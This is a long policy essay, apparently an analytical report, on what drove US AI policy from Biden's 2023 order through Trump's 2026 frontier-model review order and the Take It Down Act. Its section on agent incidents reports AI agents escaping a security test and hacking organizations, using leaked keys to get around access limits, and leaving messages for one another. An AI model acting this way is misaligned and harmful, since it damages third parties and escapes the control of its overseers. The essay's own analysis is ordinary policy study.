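The White House announced on January 29, 2024, that the reporting duty was in force. Stanford still marked it "in progress" because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply. Stanford also noted pushback from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. The pushback is weak evidence against the theory that big developers wanted the duty to burden smaller rivals, although Stanford did not identify the companies that objected.

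### The donors, the fellows and RAND

Open Philanthropy, the foundation at the center of the story, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, it recommended $2,869,940 for a group of technology policy fellows and listed the grant under both biosecurity and risks from advanced AI. Its later call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, offered training, mentoring and help finding a full-time place in an executive branch or congressional office or a think tank.

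The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar program. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it places fellows for one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and one worked on space. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon's first $2.9 million also came from Open Philanthropy. That amount is close to the size of the 2022 grant, but it may not be the same money.

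Politico's story about these fellows came out about two weeks before Biden signed the order. Fortune (2023) described it as exposing a "covertly" influential organization tied to OpenAI and Anthropic. "Covertly" seems strong for a foundation that lists its fellowship grants on its own website, though a constituent phoning a Senate office would hardly have known who paid the senator's AI adviser.

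Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation and Horizon were separate. According to The New American, a partisan right-wing magazine, he explained that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organization and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows. His account fits the documents reasonably well, since the early fellowship did carry Open Philanthropy's name. It does not address the broader complaint that a donor can influence policy by choosing which kind of expert to fund, without ever instructing one.

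Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, made a different objection in the same dispute, arguing that Open Philanthropy was promoting licenses for advanced AI that would protect a few rich firms in its own network. The foundation had backed OpenAI early on, and Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that he moved that stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. In 2023, the same money could therefore have served a fear of extinction or a commercial interest. But the order contained no licensing requirement, so if the network wanted licenses, it got much less than it asked for.

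RAND, a large research organization that has advised the Defense Department since the 1940s, had more direct access. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The most detailed account of RAND's part in the order is in a hostile letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the letter, RAND's leader acknowledged a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter also cites Politico reporting that RAND had a larger role, with a senior information scientist and others there supplying "substantial" written drafts and working especially on section 4.

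These accounts may differ only in tone. The people who sent a few pages of proposed text might call them an "initial recommendation", while a reporter might call them a "substantial" draft. Either way, RAND confirmed that it took part, and had little reason to make this up once the subject had become embarrassing.

The letter also says that the order adopted all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress in 2023. That would be full preference attainment, meaning that the policy matched everything the group asked for. It would be stronger evidence of RAND's influence if few others had made the same recommendations, or if the drafters had taken them up only after hearing from RAND. The letter attributes RAND's work to its ties to Big Tech companies and does not present RAND as acting for people who fear extinction.

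In February 2024, Politico also reported that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, two nonprofits with money from technology billionaires, had started lobbying Congress about extinction risk. Their lobbying came too late to affect the executive order Biden had signed in October 2023.

### What else led to an order in 2023

In October 2022, before most Americans had tried a chatbot, the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This non-binding document set out what people should be able to expect from automated systems, such as privacy, protection from discrimination, and a human to turn to when a computer gets something wrong. Biden's order listed the Blueprint among the steps his administration had already taken. It also required agencies to adopt practices from the Blueprint, and from a risk guide by the National Institute of Standards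 and Technology (NIST), wherever their own use of AI affected people's rights or safety. For instance, an agency would have to check for discrimination and let people challenge a decision.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the following year, senators held hearings on AI, well-known researchers called for a pause, and the president's staff needed a public position for him to take. ChatGPT's release better explains why the order came in 2023 than the Blueprint does, because algorithmic discrimination had not suddenly changed that winter.

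On July 21, 2023, Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have both employees and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The testing commitment listed dangers to look for, including weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and models making copies of themselves, along with bias and discrimination. It applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Three months later, the order told the State Department to encourage other countries to support similar commitments.

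Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the White House's work on AI, gave the Associated Press his account of what lay behind the order. He said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and had learned how little recorded speech a computer needs to clone a voice. At Camp David, Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave the president more to worry about. The anecdote made good publicity and probably exaggerates the importance of one evening. Still, Reed describes a president worrying about loss of control, and his account involves no foundation or fellow.

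Ben Buchanan, an academic who advised the White House on AI, has responded to the charge that outside donors influenced its policy. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which he was hired, to bring academics with technical knowledge into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. His reply addresses whose orders he followed, but an adviser who follows only the president's orders can still bring ideas from earlier work.

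### Did the network cause the order?

Biden would almost certainly have signed an order on AI even if Open Philanthropy had never paid for a fellow and RAND had sent the White House nothing. The Blueprint, the company commitments and the attention that followed ChatGPT would still have been there. Much of the work would have happened too, since Stanford researchers suggest that the order's short deadlines may reflect tasks agencies had already begun. At least one task, the yearly list of how agencies use AI, was already required by a law Congress passed in December 2022.

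The order's contents support the same conclusion. Public Citizen's list has 84 tasks outside section 4, three quarters of the total, and the letter to RAND links RAND's drafting mainly to section 4. A network worried mostly about extinction would have had no obvious reason to write instructions on tenant screening or unwanted robocalls. Other people in the administration wanted those instructions and could have obtained a separate order containing them.

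The fellows' placement in government is only *straw-in-the-wind* evidence of influence on the order, the weakest kind in process tracing. Politico found some of them in congressional offices, which had no part in writing the order. Fellows in federal agencies were better placed to influence it, because agencies normally comment on an order before the president signs it, but nobody has shown that a fellow's comment changed this one.

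The network might have made the order earlier or more ambitious. Showing this would require evidence that the White House had planned something later or smaller until people from the network intervened, and no such evidence is public.

### Did it cause the reporting clause?

The narrower claim, that the network caused the duty to report large models, is much better supported. It passes one *hoop test*, a test that an explanation must pass to remain viable, because RAND had access to the drafters before the text was final and reportedly concentrated on the section containing that duty.

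Seven companies had already agreed in July to test their models for risks from weapons, hacking and self-replication, and to guard their model weights. These promises cover much of what the order later made companies report. The order added legal compulsion, advance notice of training, thresholds for computing power and reports on clusters, any of which RAND might have contributed.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had recommended something close to these additions. Earlier in 2023 he told senators that companies should have to report very large computing clusters and training runs, and that cloud providers should verify customers' identities before renting them the computing power to train large models. Section 4.2 of the order covers both subjects. This is the best public evidence for the claim, because the head of an organization that helped draft the order had asked for specific and unusual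 parts of the clause months in advance.

The evidence that RAND gave the White House the idea of regulating by computing power is not conclusive, because the idea had other supporters. At the May 2023 Senate hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models to regulate, though perhaps not the best. The White House could have got the idea from OpenAI, from its own staff or from several people at once. Section 4 also includes six tasks on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so RAND's drafts may have been about something else, such as orders for synthetic DNA.

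Even if RAND did supply the clause, fear of extinction may not have been the reason. A defense research organization might want to know who is training powerful models because of spies, hackers or Chinese military programs, and Matheny made his case to the Senate in terms of national security. There is fairly good evidence that the network shaped the clause, but only the donors' known concerns and a few words in the text suggest that its advice came from fear of extinction.

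The order mentions "self-replication or propagation", and its definition of dual-use foundation models includes a passage about models evading human control. Someone concerned only about terrorists would probably have left out the passage on evasion. The first phrase is weaker evidence of concern about AI takeover, because security experts also use "propagation" for ordinary computer worms. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose founder worries about AI takeover, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and described the test when it released the model in March 2023. Self-replication then appeared in the company commitments in July and in the order in October. So the concern may have reached the White House through the companies' own safety testing, without help from RAND or the fellows.

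People worried about extreme AI risks probably shaped the clause, and without them it might not have included its thresholds. The White House would probably have sought test results from the big developers anyway, since it had just obtained their promise to run the tests. Comparing RAND's drafts with the White House's earlier and later versions could show which parts depended on RAND. The public can start requesting Biden's files in January 2030 under the presidential records law.

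### What the revocation undid

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. If the advisers had strongly influenced federal policy, some of what they wanted should have lasted beyond Biden's presidency.

The revocation is weak evidence of the administration's view of extinction risk. Trump cancelled dozens of measures in a single document, and Biden's AI order is item (ggg) on the list, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The second complaint fits the order's civil rights provisions better than its reporting duty.

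The review of agencies' work that Trump ordered three days later came too late to undo many of the one-time tasks in Biden's order, such as publishing reports and holding meetings. Of the roughly 108 requirements with deadlines in Stanford's count, about 100 had fallen due by the end of October 2024. But cancelling the order did end the continuing duties that depended on it, including the duty to report large models. That duty was the only part of the order that made AI developers regularly disclose their work, and it ended within a day because there was no finished rule behind it.

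The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because the order had never mentioned it. Raimondo had announced it on November 1, 2023, as a new body within NIST that would help carry out the order by testing models and writing standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center kept testing models under voluntary agreements with developers.

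That looks like lasting influence for the people who wanted the government to test frontier models, but parts of the order with a different origin also lasted. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on how agencies use AI. It kept the chief AI officers and minimum safeguards, such as prior testing and human oversight, for uses with serious consequences. Those safeguards come partly from the Blueprint. Officials could use both the frontier model testing and the agency rules without imposing a duty on AI companies.

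The advisers' influence left behind an office with trained staff but did not protect a single binding rule. Concern about loss of control faded from the government's instructions while concern about misuse stayed, which suggests that concern about misuse had more support outside the network. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) described the administration as close to adopting policies it had criticized for more than a year. Officials who despised the network were now considering some of the same measures. They might have arrived at them without Biden's order, but the testing office and the people who knew how to run it were already in place.

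## Trump's 2026 orders on reviewing frontier models

In late July 2026, OpenAI was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). No statute required the company to seek approval. Klare recounts that a year earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that American companies could innovate faster than foreign ones.

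### From Mythos to a signed order

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic shared it with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios, 2026) describes separate classified briefings that the two companies gave to the committee's staff.

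By early May, the White House was considering an executive order requiring the government to vet every new AI model before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing The New York Times, lists a formal government review among the options, but some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block a release. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading developers to test their models before release at CAISI, its AI testing office. This was a modest step, since Anthropic and OpenAI had, according to the Congressional Research Service, already agreed to give the department's standards institute access to major new models.

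Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He signed a revised version twelve days later without an audience. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy of the first version, and the lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared it with the signed text.

| | Plans in early May | Draft for May 21 | Order of June 2 |
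|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All new models | Those that pass a threshold in classified tests | Same as draft |
| Participation | Formal review among the options | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | First access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models are covered | Not settled | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA |
| Mandatory licensing | Not settled | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |
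| Commerce Department's part | Not settled | Officials consult the head of its standards institute | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through that institute's head |

The biggest retreat, from vetting all new models to a voluntary scheme for a few, had already happened by May 21, so whatever went wrong that morning can explain only the delay and the last round of changes.

### What Order 14409 does

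Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would coordinate their search for software flaws and distribute fixes. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get help with defensive tools, including the powerful models themselves where appropriate.

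Section 3 sets up the review. Agencies had 60 days to develop secret tests of how well models can hack and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

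The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it, though most news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. Kahn described the draft's 90 days as running up to release. If he meant public release, the two periods end at different points. A developer could then give the government 30 days and its partners another 60 under the signed order, and the public would wait as long as under the draft. BGR, which had both texts, treats the periods as directly comparable, so the government's review period may well have been cut by the full 60 days.

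Section 3(c) begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so no official can cite Section 3 as the authority for a licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the order could not have granted that authority anyway. An agency could still use a power it has under another law, such as the one on exports. The clause is therefore narrower than a ban on licensing, which is how it is usually described. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that it forbids agencies to require licenses for AI products and that it was new, but Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same sentence from the leaked draft.

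### What the order leaves out

The order does not mention extinction, loss of control, consumers or antitrust, but these omissions don't prove that such concerns played no part in it. The order doesn't mention China, Anthropic or Mythos either, although nearly every account of it starts with Mythos.

The order's failure to mention extinction is only weak evidence that fear of extinction did not influence it. The drafters worked for a president whose allies use "doomer" as an insult, so anyone among them who feared extinction had good reason to leave it out. To use invented numbers, if the order had a 70% chance of omitting extinction when that fear influenced it, and a 99% chance when it did not, someone who began with a 50% probability of influence should lower it only to about 41%.

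An order may also omit a subject because officials deal with it elsewhere. This one contains nothing about biological weapons, but CAISI already had instructions to work on them. Someone reading only the order could wrongly conclude that the administration had lost interest.

The omission of loss of control is somewhat more informative, because the drafters had Biden's order as an example. That order listed evading human control among the dangers of powerful models, and the Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in the two orders are similar. The drafters probably left this danger out deliberately, though perhaps only because hacking ability is easier to test.

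### Why the order came in the spring

Mythos is the best explanation for the order's timing. The White House had spent 2025 arguing against oversight but was planning an order within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The order also has the Treasury run a clearinghouse for software flaws, a job that would normally go to another agency, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An industry source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked what the Treasury knew about the subject. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury got the job because Treasury Secretary Bessent had played such a large part in the response to Mythos. The department's role is easier to explain if alarm about the banks prompted the drafting than if an ordinary cybersecurity review did.

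Other explanations fit the dates less well. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking for mandatory tests of powerful models, but they sent it in the week of the planned ceremony, when the draft was nearly finished. Safety advocates had been asking for such tests since at least 2023, so their requests can't explain why the White House acted in May 2026. One of Axios' sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", but that source opposed the order, so the remark is weak evidence that safety advocates got what they wanted.

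Klare also cites rogue behavior by AI models as a reason for the administration's rethinking. Some examples from laboratory tests were public before June, but the serious incidents became known in July, so they cannot have influenced a June order.

The capability mattered more than the company that announced it. By late May, according to Kahn, tests by OpenAI and by the British government's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. If Anthropic had never built Mythos, officials in Washington would probably have become just as alarmed a little later.

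CAISI was already using early access and voluntary tests, as its predecessor had under Biden, so Mythos does not explain why the government chose that response. Frazier had also proposed a similar period for officials to "kick the tires" of new models, in an article with Dean Ball, so he has some stake in defending the order. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos opened the policy window for a proposal that other people had already prepared. People worried about extreme risks may therefore have influenced the order's content indirectly, through the testing office, even if nobody consulted them in May.

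### Why 90 days became 30

David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with the president. He took part in a review of the draft order in the week of the ceremony, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to object, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that Sacks did this "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Sacks argued that reviews would slow companies down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory.

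Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Musk has denied responsibility, according to the headline of The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Politico and Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) both cited people who gave another explanation, that several chief executives invited at short notice could not come. Their absence might explain a postponed ceremony but not a shorter review.

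Industry's objections explain that much better. Three people told Cai and her colleagues that industry officials had been pushing for 14 days instead of 90, and the signed order allows 30. As a rough measure of preference attainment:

(90 − 30) / (90 − 14) = 60 / 76, or about 79%

So the officials who asked for 14 days got about four fifths of the cut they wanted. The figure would be lower for anyone who wanted no order at all, possibly including Sacks. Nor does the figure apply to the whole industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favored voluntary vetting.

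Practical difficulties could have led to the same cut. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, observed that companies had once released six models in three months. If all six had needed a 90-day review, officials would have been examining about six models at a time, compared with about two if reviews took 30 days. But several people reported that companies asked for a shorter period, and nobody seems to have reported that the agencies did.

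Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with more than the 30 days. A source said he kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, limited it to advanced models, and worked with Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, to push for the clause on licensing. All three features were already in the May draft, so the phone call did not produce them, though he may have won them in earlier negotiations. A source friendly to Sacks would have reason to present the whole order as his achievement.

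Sacks praised the signed order as no "FDA for AI", meaning that companies would not need approval as drug makers do. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), on a partisan conservative site, stresses that the text forbids a new licensing system, but the draft he had opposed forbade one too. Perhaps the shorter review satisfied him, or perhaps he was making the best of a partial defeat. BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, took the second view, arguing that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

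The other notable change, adding the commerce secretary, has little to do with any of the usual drivers. According to Kahn, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had been fighting over who would test models. Commerce got a slightly better place in the chain of consultation, but the NSA kept the final decision.

Trump gave his own reason in the Oval Office on May 21. He said that the US was leading China and everybody else, that AI was bringing in jobs, and that the order "could have been a blocker". The remark is weak evidence that China was the deciding motive, though the lead over China may well have mattered to him. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation", and a president who disliked regulation for any reason would probably have mentioned China, especially after hearing the argument from Sacks.

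Worry about the lead over China can help explain the delay in May, but it evidently did not outweigh everything else three weeks later, in June, when the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and OpenAI delay the general release of a third. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk-intelligence firm, warned that such moves could hand Chinese rivals a victory.

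### The quarrel with Anthropic

The quarrel began before Mythos, during contract talks in February. Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set such rules, and declared the company a supply chain risk.

If the quarrel had driven the government's interest in reviewing models, officials should have treated Anthropic more harshly than rivals with similar products, and in some ways they did. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5. The directive of June 12 removed Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Adam Thierer said afterward in the R Street Institute's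 *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic".

Other evidence suggests that the government was not targeting Anthropic. In early May the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation and use new Anthropic models. Anthropic called the June order "an important step", which would be surprising if the order had been aimed at the company. Then on June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's case that the government had a policy for everyone and was not singling Anthropic out.

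The government still treated the two companies differently. Anthropic got a legal directive and lost both models, while OpenAI got a request, launched with a small group of partners, and received permission for a broad release twelve days later. Resentment of Anthropic could explain why the June 12 directive was so severe, but it's a poor explanation for the order signed ten days earlier.

The quarrel's influence is clearer in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued on June 5. In it, he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare connects that power to the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum also requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service. After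 months of argument over whether a supplier could restrict the Pentagon's use of its model, "controllable" may have meant that the government, not the company, should be in charge, so the word isn't clear evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

### From voluntary review to something like licensing

When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because such overreach would chill speech and innovation. Critics with different politics soon concluded that the administration had begun to license the most powerful ones. On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, called the supposedly voluntary testing a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing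 System* (2026) made a similar charge from the left, though it acknowledged that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

They rely mainly on the same two episodes, so their agreement does not amount to several independent pieces of evidence. Both episodes are well documented. Sam Altman wrote that the limited launch of GPT-5.6 was "bad news" and came at the government's request. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It waited for permission even though it had no legal duty to get it and there were no published conditions for approval, both of which a licensing system normally has.

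The text of the June order makes industry's influence look greater than it was. The companies that objected in May gained 60 days on paper, but within a month the government was deciding when two of the leading developers could sell their best products. Five weeks after the canceled ceremony, AI executives were telling Politico that Trump's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, and they were asking for formal rules (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*).

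The wish for rules was not entirely new. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes a blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published on June 2, before either company had lost control of a launch. Later that month, OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government access should become "the long-term default". These positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted predictable rules. The positions of executives who had paid for deregulation and then asked for regulation are harder to reconcile.

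### A framework that few people have read

Order 14409 gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was finished, but would not discuss its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Companies came to the White House the next day to hear about it. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one exemption, for cheaper models that developers let others download.

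The White House then kept the framework secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), selected companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, and by September those involved were essentially relying on memory. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. There seem to be no reports of its release since.

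Claims about lobbying are hard to test because the draft rules, the large companies' edits and the final version are all secret. The companies had a chance to edit the rules, as someone who suspected regulatory capture would predict, but outsiders can't tell whether they gained anything from it. The exemption for cheaper open models suggests that the largest developers didn't get to write all the rules, unless they wanted the exemption for their own reasons.

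### The agent incidents and the September accord

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a security test and set off the hack of Hugging Face. A customer of another company, Modal Labs, was also a victim. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organizations. Anthropic later reported a fourth case, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

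The Hugging Face hack meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, because it did real harm and officials learned of it at about the same time as the public. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported two days later that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing. That day Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario".

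Some of what followed OpenAI's disclosure was already under way. The FRONTIER Act also appeared on July 23, but its main provisions had been public since June. Senator Mark Warner had proposed mandatory NSA testing before the disclosure and later cited the incident as proof that he was right.

The Hugging Face hack did not visibly change the White House's framework either. Officials finished the framework within two days of a deadline set before the hack. Axios' sources said that it contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. The hack was such an incident, so a reporting rule is one of the first things one would expect if it had reshaped the framework.

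More cases emerged in September. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how volunteers traced a separate group of agents, apparently OpenAI's, across the web. The agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left in public view and used them to get data from an FBI website on crime statistics. The researchers stressed that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database". They had got around limits on automated use of public data. The agents also left messages for one another on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. There is no public sign that this discovery by itself changed what the government did.

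The run of incidents seems to have influenced the accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29, the same day he ordered agencies to rename AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model's aims match what its makers intended). An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".

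That last commitment goes beyond the June order, whose section on prosecutions dealt only with misuse. It covers a model that breaks in without anyone intending it to, which is an early and limited form of loss of control. Three of the signatories had disclosed such break-ins during the summer, and the wording matches those incidents so closely that they very probably prompted it. The accord also brought back the word "alignment", which the Congressional Research Service had associated in July with the approach of Biden's rescinded order.

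The incidents do less to explain why the government chose a voluntary accord over a law. Senators had been negotiating a safety bill that month, but the talks had stopped by the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the summer's failures. The accord would also have suited anyone who wanted to prevent legislation. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

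The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks but creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord says Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into law. Until they do, the federal government's formal test for a covered frontier model remains the one in the June order, which measures how well a model can hack.

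## Consumer harm as a cause of statutes and enforcement

In the Take It Down Act of May 2025, Congress required websites to remove fake nude pictures when the people shown in them ask. By September 2026, a website that ignored such a request from a teenager could face federal penalties. The accord of that month says AI companies should keep their models from hacking people, but nobody can take a company to court for breaking it.

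If fear of extinction were the stronger driver, it should have produced at least as much binding action as harm to identifiable people.

| Federal action | Harm to identifiable people | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statute mainly about the problem | Take It Down Act (2025) | None |
| Other AI measures that passed one chamber | DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes (Senate, 2024 and 2026); KIDS Act (House, 2026) | None of the main proposals |
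| Duty on companies under a president's order | None | Reports on large models (2024–2025), though the motive is uncertain |
| Federal Trade Commission cases | Several since 2023 | None |

Harm to identifiable people has led to more federal action on AI than extinction risk has, but it has produced only one statute, compared with none for extinction risk. That one law could have passed for reasons that had little to do with the people harmed.

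### How the Take It Down Act passed

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photos of her and her friends into nude pictures, then spread them on Snapchat. Her mother tried for months to get them removed, but they stayed up until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company almost nine months later. Also in October 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys there had made similar pictures of them. Berry and one of the New Jersey girls, Francesca Mani, both began campaigning for a law.

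Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, sponsored a matching version in the House. Under the law, websites and apps that host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC's summary. The deadline closely addresses Berry's complaint, which suggests that her case influenced the bill's content as well as its publicity.

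In 2016, Representative Jackie Speier proposed making it a federal crime to publish real intimate images without consent. In 2022, Congress let victims sue over such images but did not make publishing them a crime. The 2025 act covers real photographs as well as fakes, so AI may be a better explanation for why Congress finally acted than for what the law does.

Melania Trump often gets credit for the law, but her public campaign for it began after the Senate had passed the bill twice. The Senate first passed it without objection in December 2024. Congressional leaders then included it in a year-end spending deal, which collapsed when Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the deal as a whole. The Senate passed the bill again on February 13, 2025. The First Lady began her campaign on March 3, at a meeting in the Capitol with Berry and Mani. Her campaign can't explain either Senate vote, but it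 could well explain why the House, which had let the bill die in December, passed it 409–2 within eight weeks of that meeting. The president had also told Congress that he would sign it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban took effect when Trump signed the law on May 19, 2025, and platforms had one year to set up a removal process (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult can bring up to two years in prison, and one of a minor up to three. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove copies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the FTC will treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice, so Congress gave the agency a new use for its existing powers. Enforcement began on May 19, 2026, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

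Companies had little reason to fight the bill. Meta, Snap, Google and Microsoft all supported it, and ZwillGen points out that platforms are protected from lawsuits if they remove an image that turns out to be lawful. The main objections came from civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which feared that people would use false complaints to get legal speech taken down. The victims' cases probably caused the law, in that Cruz would not have written the bill without them. They might not have been enough to overcome determined industry opposition, and the chatbot bills are a better test of that.

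### The deaths of chatbot users

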